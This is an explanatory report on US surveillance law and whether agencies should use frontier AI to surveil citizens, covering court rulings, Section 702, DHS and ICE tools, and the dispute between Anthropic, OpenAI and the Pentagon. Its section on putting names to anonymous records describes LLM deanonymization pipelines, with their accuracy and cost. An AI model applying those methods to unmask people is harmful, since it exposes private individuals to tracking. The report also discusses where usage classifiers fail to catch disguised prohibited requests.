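# Should US government agencies use frontier AI models for domestic surveillance of citizens?

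## What US law counts as surveillance

US government agencies hold or can buy more data about Americans than their staff can read. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, can read it for them. AI companies, civil-liberties groups and the Trump administration have disagreed since 2025 about whether agencies should use these models for domestic surveillance of citizens.

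In ordinary speech, domestic surveillance is any government monitoring of people inside the country. US law has no single definition that broad. A constitutional rule governs searches, several statutes govern particular ways of obtaining information, and agency rules cover some of what remains. The closest thing to a statutory definition is in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), the main law on spying inside the United States for foreign-intelligence purposes. FISA defines "electronic surveillance" by how an agency acquires information, such as using a device to intercept the contents of a call or to monitor someone in circumstances where the police would need a warrant. The definition does not cover searching or cross-referencing records that an agency already holds.

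Government agents need a court order to listen to a phone's calls. Courts have treated wiretaps as searches since *Katz v. United States* (1967), even when the wiretaps are short. The police in *Katz* had recorded only 18 minutes, as the Supreme Court noted in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). But an agency can buy records of where the same phone has been. Apps on the phone log its location, a data broker (a company that compiles and resells personal data) acquires the logs, and the agency pays the broker for access. Defence and intelligence agencies say they need no court order for this, according to the brief that the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology filed in support of the AI company Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

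Most US surveillance rules govern how agencies collect data, for example by wiretap. When an agency buys data, private companies have already collected it, and the agency only has to pay for it and analyze it. The rules place far fewer limits on what an agency may do with data it already has, and AI models are used at that later stage.

### Searches and the third-party doctrine

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Under *Katz*, the government conducts a search when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Police who search for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant, which a magistrate may issue only on probable cause and with a specific scope. These rules don't apply if the government's act is not a search, so a great deal of litigation is about what counts as a search.

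Two Supreme Court cases from the 1970s put many records outside the Fourth Amendment's protection. *United States v. Miller* (1976) held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the bank's copies of his cheques and deposit slips, because he had shared the information voluntarily and taken the risk that the bank would pass it on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the numbers a person dials on a landline. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. Read literally, it would leave little of a modern phone's contents protected, since emails, photographs and calendars are often stored on companies' servers. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who would abandon the doctrine, complained again in *Chatrie* that it "lets the government search almost whatever it wants whenever it wants".

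*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the location records police can get without a warrant. Police investigating a string of robberies had, without one, ordered a wireless carrier to hand over seven days of a suspect's cell-site records, which show roughly where a phone was each time it connected to the network. The Court held that this was a search. It reasoned that location records reveal far more than a list of dialled numbers, and that people don't really "share" them, because carrying a phone is close to unavoidable. The Court was also troubled that the records exist for everyone, suspect or not, and let police retrace the movements of someone nobody was watching at the time. It did not decide whether getting fewer than seven days of records would count as a search.

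*Chatrie* answered that on 29 June 2026. After a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in 2019, the police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to produce location data for every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google gave them anonymised data on 19 users. The police narrowed the list to nine and then to three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to matter, and that Chatrie had chosen to switch on Google's Location History feature. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected both arguments. She reasoned that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that the police took their two hours from a database that logged a phone's position about every two minutes, day and night. Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have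 based it on property law, reasoning that the log belonged to Chatrie. Three justices dissented. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

The third-party doctrine survives in reduced form. A commentary in the National Law Review describes the Court as looking for an "escape hatch" from the doctrine without overruling it. The Fourth Amendment still does not protect bank records, and for many digital records it is unclear whether it does. According to the lawyer Fallon, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held before *Chatrie* that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records. Kagan remarked that users reasonably regard the emails and photographs they store with Google as their own. This suggests that people can expect privacy in records a company holds, but she did not need the point to decide a case about location.

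### The statutes, and the order that needs no court

Congress added further protections in the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The Act requires the government to get a warrant, court order or subpoena before it can demand certain data from companies that provide communication or remote computing services, and customers can sue a provider that improperly discloses their records. Data brokers are not providers under the Act, so a broker can sell the police location records from a weather app, even though a phone company would need legal process before giving them similar records.

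*The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), a report by the non-partisan Congressional Research Service, sets out FISA's basic rule. To carry out electronic surveillance for foreign-intelligence purposes, the government must ordinarily show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. The application must describe the target and propose ways to minimise what agencies gather about "U.S. persons", a category that covers citizens, lawful permanent residents and some US organisations. The Attorney General can authorise surveillance without the court's approval only in narrow cases, such as on lines used only by foreign powers, and only where there is no substantial likelihood of picking up a U.S. person's communications.

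Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, let agencies target foreigners abroad without an order for each one. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence wrote a certification with rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the communications collected. The court reviewed those rules and could approve the whole programme for up to a year. The government could then direct US communications companies to assist. According to the ACLU and CDT, the programme targets nearly 300,000 foreign people and organisations and collects hundreds of millions of communications a year.

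Many of those communications have an American at one end. Officials call this incidental collection because the American was not the target. The two groups object to the word "incidental" because it suggests a small accident, and they believe that gathering such exchanges was one of the statute's purposes. Agencies keep the messages for years, and an analyst can search them for an American's name without the individual court order that FISA would have required to tap that American's phone. Unusually, US law regulates analysis here. The court had to find the search rules consistent with the Fourth Amendment, and the statute placed extra restrictions on the FBI because it is also a police force. But the statute did not impose a general warrant requirement on searches for Americans. Congress made 56 changes to the section in 2024, and according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress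 can't quit — and can't explain*, supporters and critics disagree about what the numbers since then show.

Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026 after two short extensions in the spring, but surveillance continues because orders already issued remain valid until they expire. Lawmakers say the court had approved another year in March, and *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the last day as 17 March 2027. In the meantime, companies must still comply, though they can challenge a directive before the court. As of late November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were pressing for renewal before the new Congress sits. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that they might use the annual defence bill. If nothing replaces the section, agencies will generally have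 to go back to seeking individual orders.

They might also turn to the president. A week before the lapse, the Republican chairs of the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees urged the administration to draft, "if necessary", an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap, according to the Congressional Research Service. There is a precedent in Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981. It is the basis for much of what the National Security Agency (NSA) collects outside the United States, and no court approves those programmes. They pick up Americans' data because emails and files travel through foreign cables and are stored on foreign servers. Press reports from 2013 and 2014, cited by the ACLU and CDT, described the NSA gathering nearly five billion phone-location records and almost 200 million text messages a day, and intercepting data as they moved between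 Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad.

### How agencies read the rules on buying data

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), part of the Pentagon, said in a January 2021 memo that it read *Carpenter* as a "narrow" decision that did not address purchases or collection for "national security". By then it had been buying location data from phones in the United States for two and a half years. It kept the US location points in a separate database, which staff could search only with approval from officials inside the agency, and no judge was involved. Ronald Moultrie, a senior Pentagon official, took the same position in a December 2023 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat and long-standing critic of surveillance. Moultrie confirmed that defence intelligence units buy "location data from phones located in the United States" and maintained that *Carpenter* does not require them to get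 a court order for data on sale to the public.

The New York Times reported on the DIA memo a week after its date. The ACLU and CDT quote both documents in their 2026 brief to attack the reasoning. They also describe how some of the data reach the military. X-Mode paid developers to put its code in their apps, including a weather app and popular Muslim prayer and dating apps. The code sent users' locations to X-Mode, which sold them to military customers. Several Pentagon agencies, including the NSA, have bought internet-traffic records that can reveal which websites a person visits. The FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Internal Revenue Service and the Department of Homeland Security also buy commercial data.

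In 2022, an advisory panel to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the spy agencies, gave further reasons why *Carpenter* might not apply to data the government buys. Intelligence gathering might fall under the "special need" cases, in which courts relax the warrant rule for purposes other than ordinary policing. The seller's consent might also be enough, at least when the person the data describe is not there to object. But the panel also warned that commercial data "can be misused to pry into private lives", and wrote that the government could never have compelled billions of people to carry tracking devices, yet smartphones have had that effect.

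The agencies do have written rules. A 2016 Pentagon manual lets defence intelligence units intentionally collect publicly available information about U.S. persons if they reasonably believe it necessary for one of their functions, and it counts anything the public can get "by subscription or purchase" as publicly available. A 2024 framework from the Director of National Intelligence's office on commercially available information tells agencies to limit their collection of sensitive personal data "to the maximum extent feasible", where "consistent with" the agency's "mission or administrative need". These policies constrain a conscientious official, but the executive branch wrote them for itself and can rewrite them. The ACLU and CDT also worry that, because of the word "intentionally", an agency could buy a worldwide dataset, say it was seeking foreigners' data, keep the Americans' records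 that came with it, and search them later.

*Chatrie* came after all of these documents, and it weakens the agencies' reading without settling the matter. The majority opinion never discusses purchases. The case involved a company under legal compulsion, and the Supreme Court's summary of its holding says that police intrude on privacy when they "demand" location records, so a government lawyer would start by arguing that a purchase is not a demand. But elsewhere the Court describes the search as happening when police "acquire" or "access" the data, which describes a purchase just as well. The Court also rejects the idea that people who do ordinary things on their phones have shared information that companies may then freely pass to the government, and the argument from the seller's consent depends on a very similar idea. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, described the new rule as requiring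 a warrant whenever police take any phone-location information from a third party. Dissenters often describe a ruling at its widest, so this is weak evidence of what a later court would do.

An intelligence agency could still argue that a case about a bank robbery does not govern foreign intelligence, and that it is buying data any advertiser can buy. Even a ruling against the agency on location data would leave open whether it could buy browsing records and most of the other data that brokers sell.

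### Why courts seldom settle the question

Secrecy keeps many of these questions away from judges. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Justice Department lawyers secretly approved an NSA programme of warrantless wiretapping, and the public saw their reasoning only years later. The government also collected records of virtually every phone call in the country for nearly a decade. It relied on its interpretation of a law that let it obtain business records "relevant" to foreign-intelligence investigations, which the public learned of through leaks by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. In both cases officials could say that the programme was lawful, and outsiders could not check the legal reasoning. The surveillance court's orders are classified too, though the government often publishes redacted versions months later. In the spring of 2026 the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee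 asked for the March order on Section 702 to be made public within 15 days. As of 22 June, the Congressional Research Service had found no sign that it had been released.

People who suspect that an agency is watching them can sue, but they must first show standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was about to, which the government does not confirm. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, got further by relying on public evidence about how the NSA taps internet cables. An appeals court ended that case in 2021 under the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence, and sometimes stop a suit, when a trial would expose national-security information.

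Criminal defendants have standing because the government is using the evidence against them, but they may never learn where it came from. The ACLU and CDT describe a practice called parallel construction, in which agents rebuild a trail of evidence from an ordinary source to hide the surveillance that started it. Even if defendants show that a search was unconstitutional, the court may still admit the evidence. The trial judge in Chatrie's case found that the geofence warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith.

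A purchase is harder still to challenge, because no company receives an order it could resist. The police in Virginia first asked for more data on all 19 users whose phones were near the credit union. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out in her concurrence that they narrowed the list only because Google insisted. A data broker is paid for the records, so it has little reason to insist on a shorter list.

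## What frontier models add to surveillance

A location dataset from a broker lists device numbers, coordinates and times. Even if an agency can buy it without a warrant, someone still has to work out whose phone is whose, connect each person to other records and decide whether any of it matters. Dean Ball, who drafted much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks the government leaves most such data unread because it lacks the staff. In an interview with Ezra Klein, excerpted in New Savanna's *Government surveillance and AI (the Pentagon vs. Anthropic)* (2026), Ball recalled that one intelligence agency had estimated it would need eight million analysts to process a year's collection. He couldn't remember which agency, so the figure is only a rough sign of scale.

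### From records to profiles

The work has roughly five steps, and agencies had software for parts of it long before language models. The first step is to merge records. A database can easily join two tables that share a phone number and, with more effort, match names that clerks spelled differently. It works poorly on a scanned warrant or a paragraph from an informant, where the address could be anywhere in the text. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system at the core of a frontier AI model, can find the address whatever the layout or language.

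An analyst then has to identify the people behind anonymous data. Researchers did this with structured data in the 2000s by matching anonymous Netflix ratings to public reviews on the film site IMDb. Identifying someone from ordinary writing usually took a skilled investigator.

The third step is to summarise the information about each person. Older systems could fill in a template with someone's age, address and vehicles, but only a human reader or a language model can turn ten years of forum posts into a paragraph about the writer's job, health and politics.

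Software has ranked and flagged people for decades, but only by patterns that a programmer could define using database fields, such as two border trips in a week. With a language model, an official can write the criterion as an ordinary sentence ("people who seem angry about the new dam") and apply it to unsorted text. An official can also ask the model which people on a list used to work together, and then ask a follow-up, without knowing how to write a database query.

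### Putting names to anonymous records

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent, meaning a model that can run web searches and choose what to look up next, could identify people from their online posts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose public profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the agent's answers could be checked. The researchers had an LLM summarise each user's posts and strip out names, usernames and web addresses, then gave the summaries to the agent. It named 226 users correctly (67%), named the wrong person for 25 and gave no name for the rest, so about 90% of its guesses were right.

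It is hard to tell how much of that success came from the search engine, so the team also built a method for matching two fixed sets of profiles, which is closer to what an agency with two databases would do. They searched for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. An LLM summarized the biographical details in each account. The software converted each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts similar texts close together, and selected the 100 accounts nearest to each LinkedIn profile. One model then chose the most likely match or none, and a stronger model checked the choice and gave it a confidence score. The researchers could reduce mistakes by requiring a higher score, but they would then get fewer matches.

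With the threshold set so that 99% of matches were correct, the method found 45.1% of the people. Without the two reasoning models, it found 4.4%. An adaptation of the Netflix technique, which compared lists of details such as employers, cities and programming languages, found 0.1%.

The method did much worse when it had less information. The team also split each Reddit user's film discussions into two profiles and tried to match them. At the 99% standard, they matched only 2.8% of users. At a looser 90% standard, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned just one film in both profiles, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

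People who link a forum account to their LinkedIn page probably leave more clues than people trying to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues accept this, but argue that a well-calibrated method should identify fewer ordinary users without making more wrong guesses about them. Every LinkedIn profile in their main test had a match in the pool, but an agency looking for the author of an anonymous post could not count on a match existing. The agency's pool would also be larger, and going from 1,000 accounts to 89,000 cut the share found from 68.3% to 55.2% at the 90% standard. The researchers project 27% for 100 million accounts, but that extends the trend to a pool more than a thousand times larger than any they tested.

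A newer test, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), got similar results with different text. Wen and Li used a model to write 822 fictional interviews about work, each based on the web pages of a real person who had answered questions on Reddit under their own name. The best five of 15 set-ups correctly identified 47% to 48% of the people. Two of those five used models that anyone can download, so an agency could run them on its own computers. In six set-ups, answers the model labelled high-confidence were right 89% to 97% of the time, so a user could discard most of the wrong names, without checking them, by keeping only those answers. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the average success rate, so deliberate deception still offers some protection. Everyone in this test had a public web presence, which again makes them easier to identify than a random citizen.

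Language models have less of an advantage over classical matching programs when the data are already in neat columns. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on the task of re-identifying people in Netflix's anonymized movie ratings, using very little data per person. LLM agents identified 79.2% of people, and a classical matching program identified 56.0%.

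The closest test for the location data that brokers sell comes from Switzerland. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, simulated three weeks of phone locations around the real homes and workplaces of 43 volunteers. Their AI agents worked out where each phone spent its nights and working days, and converted those points into addresses. They checked a Swiss federal register to see whether the home was a single house or an apartment building, then searched directories, company websites and social media for a resident who matched the workplace. The agents returned 19 names, and 18 were right. The researchers' own web searches suggested that only 25 of the 43 could be named from public sources. In 2007, another researcher tried something similar with GPS traces from 172 drivers and an online phone directory, and named about 5% of them.

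Forty-three volunteers are too few to estimate a rate for any country, and real traces are messier than simulated ones. On the other hand, the Swiss agents could use only public sources, while a US agency could also search government files.

### What the reading costs

AI companies usually charge by the token, a chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose an agency holds 50,000 tokens of records, about the length of a short novel, on each of one million people. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a model could read all 50 billion tokens for $50,000. Prices vary between models, and any summaries the model writes would cost extra. An analyst reading 250 words a minute would need two and a half hours per person, so the same job would take about 1,250 full-time analysts a year.

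By the same arithmetic, Ball's eight million analysts would read about 320 trillion tokens a year if they did nothing but read. A model could read that much for $320 million at the assumed price. This is a comparison of reading labour and not a budget, because much of what an intelligence agency collects is audio and images.

Investigating people costs far more than reading about them. Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 for each profile their agent investigated, and Thees and colleagues paid an average of $2.24 per person, with each attempt taking about 17 minutes. At those prices, an agency could try to identify the owners of a million phones for a few million dollars. Trying to identify all of the roughly 260 million American adults would cost more than $500 million at the $2.24 average. Agencies already sign contracts large enough to cover the smaller project. Immigration and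 Customs Enforcement (ICE) agreed to pay $12.2 million for one AI tool that supposedly maps immigrants' routines and real-time locations, according to Jacobin's *ICE Just Signed a $12 Million Deal to Track Migrants With AI* (2026).

### Documented federal uses

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE and the Border Patrol, publishes an inventory of its AI uses. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the January 2026 inventory has 238 entries and that more than 80% of its risk-management fields are empty. Law enforcement is the leading category, with 35 uses that DHS rates "high impact" (Nextgov, *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI*, 2026). The inventory omits classified and sensitive uses, so it doesn't show what the intelligence agencies do.

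Since June 2025, ICE has used ELITE, a tool from the data-analysis contractor Palantir, to find people it might deport. According to DHS's inventory entry for the tool, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, commercial LLMs extract addresses from rap sheets and warrants, and officers review the results. DHS rates the tool as not high-impact because its output is "limited to normalized address data". 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, which draws on internal ICE material, describes a broader tool that maps potential targets, with a dossier on each person and a score for how likely the address is to be current. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) cites reporting and sworn testimony that ICE also uses the tool to pick out "target rich" areas.

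Both descriptions could be accurate. The language model might only extract addresses, while ordinary software draws the map. But those addresses affect where officers go, which makes the low-impact rating hard to defend.

DHS does not name the model in ELITE, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is a frontier one. The tool's full data sources are not public either. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that DHS never published the privacy assessment the law requires, and that new staff could use the app before they had passed background checks. Warrants and criminal records cover citizens as well as foreigners, but it is unknown how many citizens' records pass through ELITE.

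ICE has a second LLM tool, also from Palantir, for tips from the public. Since May 2025 it has summarised each web tip and suggested a case category, according to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*. DHS does not name this model either. Anyone can be the subject of a tip, so the tool almost certainly processes some information about citizens.

The State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme is aimed at foreigners. Officials told Axios in March 2025 that it includes AI-assisted review of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts, looking for apparent support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups (*State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students*, 2025). The government reportedly revoked or terminated thousands of student visas under the policy that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations*.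 Officials did not tell Axios which AI they were using, so it could be anything from a keyword filter to a frontier model.

When the department reads a student's social media account, it also reads replies from Americans, and there is no public explanation of what it does with those posts. In UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), three labour unions allege that the government uses AI to look for disfavoured opinions among foreigners living lawfully in the country. They also allege that many citizens have stopped speaking out online for fear of making their foreign relatives and colleagues targets. A court would still have to test these claims.

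The Border Patrol does collect citizens' data, but no language model is known to be involved. In *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*, Tau and Burke (2025) found that the agency monitors millions of American drivers through a network of licence-plate cameras, some of them hidden in traffic barrels. An algorithm flags unusual routes, and agents ask local police to find a reason to stop the car. Sheriff's deputies in Texas stopped Alek Schott after he drove from Houston to a town near the border, stayed overnight and went to a business meeting with a colleague. They held him for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. Tau and Burke could not determine how the algorithm defines an unusual route.

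Border Patrol teams also study Americans' financial activity, according to 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits*. An analyst's tip led Montana police to stop a man driving home from his job at a licensed cannabis farm in California. The agency would not tell reporters what financial data it monitors, according to The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data*. The agency said its work follows the law and privacy protections.

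Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, searches social media with a tool that translates text, recognises objects in pictures and finds phone numbers and email addresses the agency didn't have. DHS's inventory entry, *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, classifies the tool as natural language processing, a broad label for software that handles text, and not as generative AI, which suggests an older kind of model. The entry says the tool went into operation in January 2025 but lists testing and the impact assessment as still in progress. It also has "No" in the field for personally identifiable information, which seems inconsistent with finding people's email addresses. DHS doesn't say whether the agency filters out citizens.

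ICE uses commercial language models, and the Border Patrol analyses citizens' movements in bulk. But these inventories and reports don't show any agency using a named frontier model for bulk analysis of citizens' data, though classified work could be quite different.

### Errors at scale

Suppose an agency uses a system to screen 260 million adults, 1,000 of whom are plotting an attack. The system catches 99% of plotters and correctly clears 99% of everyone else. It flags 990 plotters and about 2.6 million other people, so only about one flagged person in 2,600 is a plotter.

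A second check would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. With the same accuracy, it would cut the number of innocent people flagged to about 26,000 while still flagging 980 plotters, and a third check would leave about 260 innocent people and 970 plotters. Cheap models make repeated checks affordable. But a second model given the same misleading records is likely to make the same mistake, and agencies have so few real plotters to test on that they could not easily confirm that even the first check has a 99% success rate.

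The agency could also flag only the strongest cases, but then it would miss most of the plotters. Lermen and colleagues found this trade-off in another test on Reddit accounts. They estimated that if only one in 10,000 of the people they searched for had a matching account, they could keep 90% of their matches correct but would find only about 9% of those accounts.

The problem mostly disappears when many people have the trait being sought. If the same system looked for an opinion held by one adult in ten, about 92% of the people it flagged would hold it. A system too inaccurate to find terrorists could still produce a fairly reliable list of a government's critics.

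Agencies seldom publish real error rates. A former Border Patrol agent told Tau and Burke that his unit found contraband in 85% of stops once he had learned the patterns. A former official elsewhere knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. The deputy who stopped Schott said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens", which Schott's lawyers took to mean that most searches find nothing. Two recollections and a passing comment can't establish an error rate.

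Face recognition, which compares a photograph with a database of faces and needs no language model, has a longer record of mistakes. By March 2026, US police had wrongfully arrested someone after a face recognition match in at least 12 known cases. Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app used by immigration officers, misidentified one woman twice during a raid, according to reporting cited by Hendrix. ICE had described the app's results as a "definitive" determination of immigration status. These cases don't show how often a language model would be wrong. They do bear on the safeguard that DHS relies on for ELITE, which is that an officer reviews the output before anyone acts on it, because an officer who regards a match as definitive has little reason to check it.

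## How AI companies limit surveillance, and the dispute with the Trump administration

Agencies that use a commercial model have to accept the developer's conditions or negotiate new ones. In September 2025, two senior Trump administration officials complained to the news site Semafor about Anthropic's conditions. Anthropic had declined requests by federal law enforcement contractors to use its Claude models for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the limits affected the FBI, the Secret Service and ICE.

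The officials, who spoke anonymously, suspected Anthropic of enforcing its rules selectively based on politics and of using vague terms that it could interpret broadly. One thought the company was making a moral judgement about how the police do their jobs. The limits were awkward for contractors because, in some cases, Claude was the only top-tier model cleared for top-secret work. Anthropic declined to comment.

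### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic restricted police use of its models well before Trump returned to office. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) banned "any law enforcement application", with two exceptions. Police could use the models for back-office work, such as accounting and summarising documents, and for some data analysis, such as searches for missing persons. The policy also banned covert tracking and predictive policing. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) kept these limits. Anthropic therefore didn't write them to obstruct this administration, although the wording can't show whether it enforced them evenly.

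The complaint about vagueness is stronger. A rewritten policy took effect two days before Semafor's report. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) says the old exceptions had sometimes made it hard to tell what was permitted, and that the rewrite clarified the limits without changing them. Police could still use Claude for "appropriate" analysis, but a contractor can't tell from that word what is allowed. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* quotes a rule in the new version against tracking a person's "physical location, emotional state, or communication without their consent". Suspects seldom consent, so a literal reading would rule out most police surveillance, even when a judge has approved it.

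The current, more detailed policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, customers may not target or track people without consent by monitoring their movements, online activities, communications or associations, including "through analysis of previously collected data". US law largely doesn't restrict such analysis. Customers also may not use Claude to decide or suggest whom to investigate, arrest or detain, or to unmask anonymous people in order to surveil them. They may use it for legal research and for aggregated or anonymised analysis, as long as the work doesn't serve a banned purpose.

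Since at least June 2024, the policy has let Anthropic adjust its restrictions for "certain governmental customers" if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced exceptions that allowed selected agencies to use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis", such as identifying covert influence campaigns.

The Pentagon's terms were looser still, and by January 2026 they also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's ruling in the lawsuit that Anthropic later brought. But the terms had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and lethal autonomous warfare. The court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban. The company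 couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk score that a monitoring tool gave each one.

### OpenAI's wording

Other developers also restricted surveillance in 2025, but they gave more specific examples and often made exceptions for the police, according to Albergotti. OpenAI's general policy at the time banned "unauthorized monitoring of individuals". This allowed any monitoring authorised by someone with the power to do so, whether a judge or one of the agency's own officials. The Defense Intelligence Agency's own officials, for example, authorised its searches of location data.

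OpenAI agreed terms with the Pentagon for classified work on 27 February 2026, the day after Anthropic refused to drop its two bans. Under the main clauses, set out in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon may use the models for "all lawful purposes" but not for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". Its intelligence work must comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon directives.

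Almost any rule is a constraint, so an agency could argue that monitoring under its own internal guidelines isn't "unconstrained". The Pentagon's lawyers could also argue that purchased records aren't "private information", because the department's manual counts data for sale as publicly available.

On 2 March OpenAI published additional language in which the Pentagon agreed that the system would not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and that this ruled out "deliberate" tracking or monitoring, including with purchased personal data. This covers surveillance of even one American, whereas Anthropic's Pentagon terms covered only "mass" surveillance. Under Anthropic's terms, an agency could monitor a few hundred people and deny that this was "mass". A Lawfare writer who supported Anthropic's lawsuit still advised the company that its red lines "need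 some refinement".

"Intentionally" and "deliberate" leave the same gap as the Pentagon's manual, because an agency can say it didn't intend to monitor Americans whose records came with data it bought on foreigners. It would have trouble saying so once an analyst searched for an American by name. But because the new clause begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", a government lawyer could argue that it bans only what those laws already ban. OpenAI reads the clause as a full ban on domestic surveillance.

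A simpler limit is on who may use the system. OpenAI says the Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This limit should also apply to the Defense Intelligence Agency.

In response to doubts about the contract's wording, OpenAI says it doesn't rely on wording alone. The models run only in the cloud, behind safeguards that OpenAI controls, including programs called classifiers that screen for prohibited uses. OpenAI staff with security clearances work alongside the government, and the company could end the contract if the Pentagon broke it. In a leaked memo to his staff, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater".

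That seems too harsh, since OpenAI's set-up gives it a chance to notice a violation, which Anthropic lacked. A classifier could probably recognise a request to list the people at a protest. It would have more trouble recognising a violation in a request to extract addresses from a batch of documents, which is how DHS describes the language model's job in ICE's ELITE tool. OpenAI's staff would also have to decide what counts as "deliberate", and the public can't see how they decide.

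OpenAI also says that the contract holds the Pentagon to today's surveillance laws even if Congress or the department later loosens them. This isn't obvious from the published clauses, which cite the current version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date but don't specify a version of FISA or the other surveillance authorities.

In September 2026 The Intercept published another contract document, obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. In it, the Pentagon asks OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). OpenAI says the document was an early draft and that it rejected the language. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the files it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was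 the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

A separate document shows that OpenAI and the government signed some version of this contract update on 6 February, three weeks before they agreed to the classified terms. The dispute over the draft doesn't establish what those later terms require, but it does show that the Pentagon wanted a model that seldom refused. A model's refusals can help prevent prohibited uses.

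Google and xAI also signed agreements in 2025 to develop military prototypes of their models, as did Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Four test cases

The table applies Anthropic's and OpenAI's wording to four uses. The Pentagon contracts don't bind ICE or the FBI, so the last three columns show how those terms would apply if the agency had signed them.

| Use | Anthropic: general policy | Anthropic: Pentagon terms | OpenAI: 28 February | OpenAI: 2 March |
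|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a phone seized under a warrant | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
| Ranking home addresses for ICE from bought data that includes citizens | Barred | Unclear | Allowed | Unclear |
| Listing everyone whose phone was at a protest | Barred | Barred | Unclear | Barred |
| Searching Section 702 data for Americans' messages | Barred | Unclear | Allowed | Unclear |

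The seized phone is legally the easiest case, but two of the four texts leave unclear whether AI may be used to search it. Anthropic's general policy bans monitoring people's communications in police investigations, even after the police have collected them. Yet it permits legal analysis by law enforcement, and its older versions allowed the police to summarise documents. Under OpenAI's March terms, reading an American's messages is plainly deliberate, so the answer depends on whether "Consistent with applicable laws" allows a search approved by a judge.

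It is unclear whether two of the texts prohibit ICE's address list, because ICE would be looking for foreigners and citizens would only happen to be in the data. However, lawful permanent residents are U.S. persons, and ICE can deport them in some circumstances. If ICE ranked their addresses, it would be deliberately tracking U.S. persons, which the March terms prohibit. OpenAI's February terms allow the list as long as ICE bought the data lawfully.

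Those February terms leave the protest case open because *Chatrie* didn't settle whether an agency needs a warrant for phone-location data that it buys.

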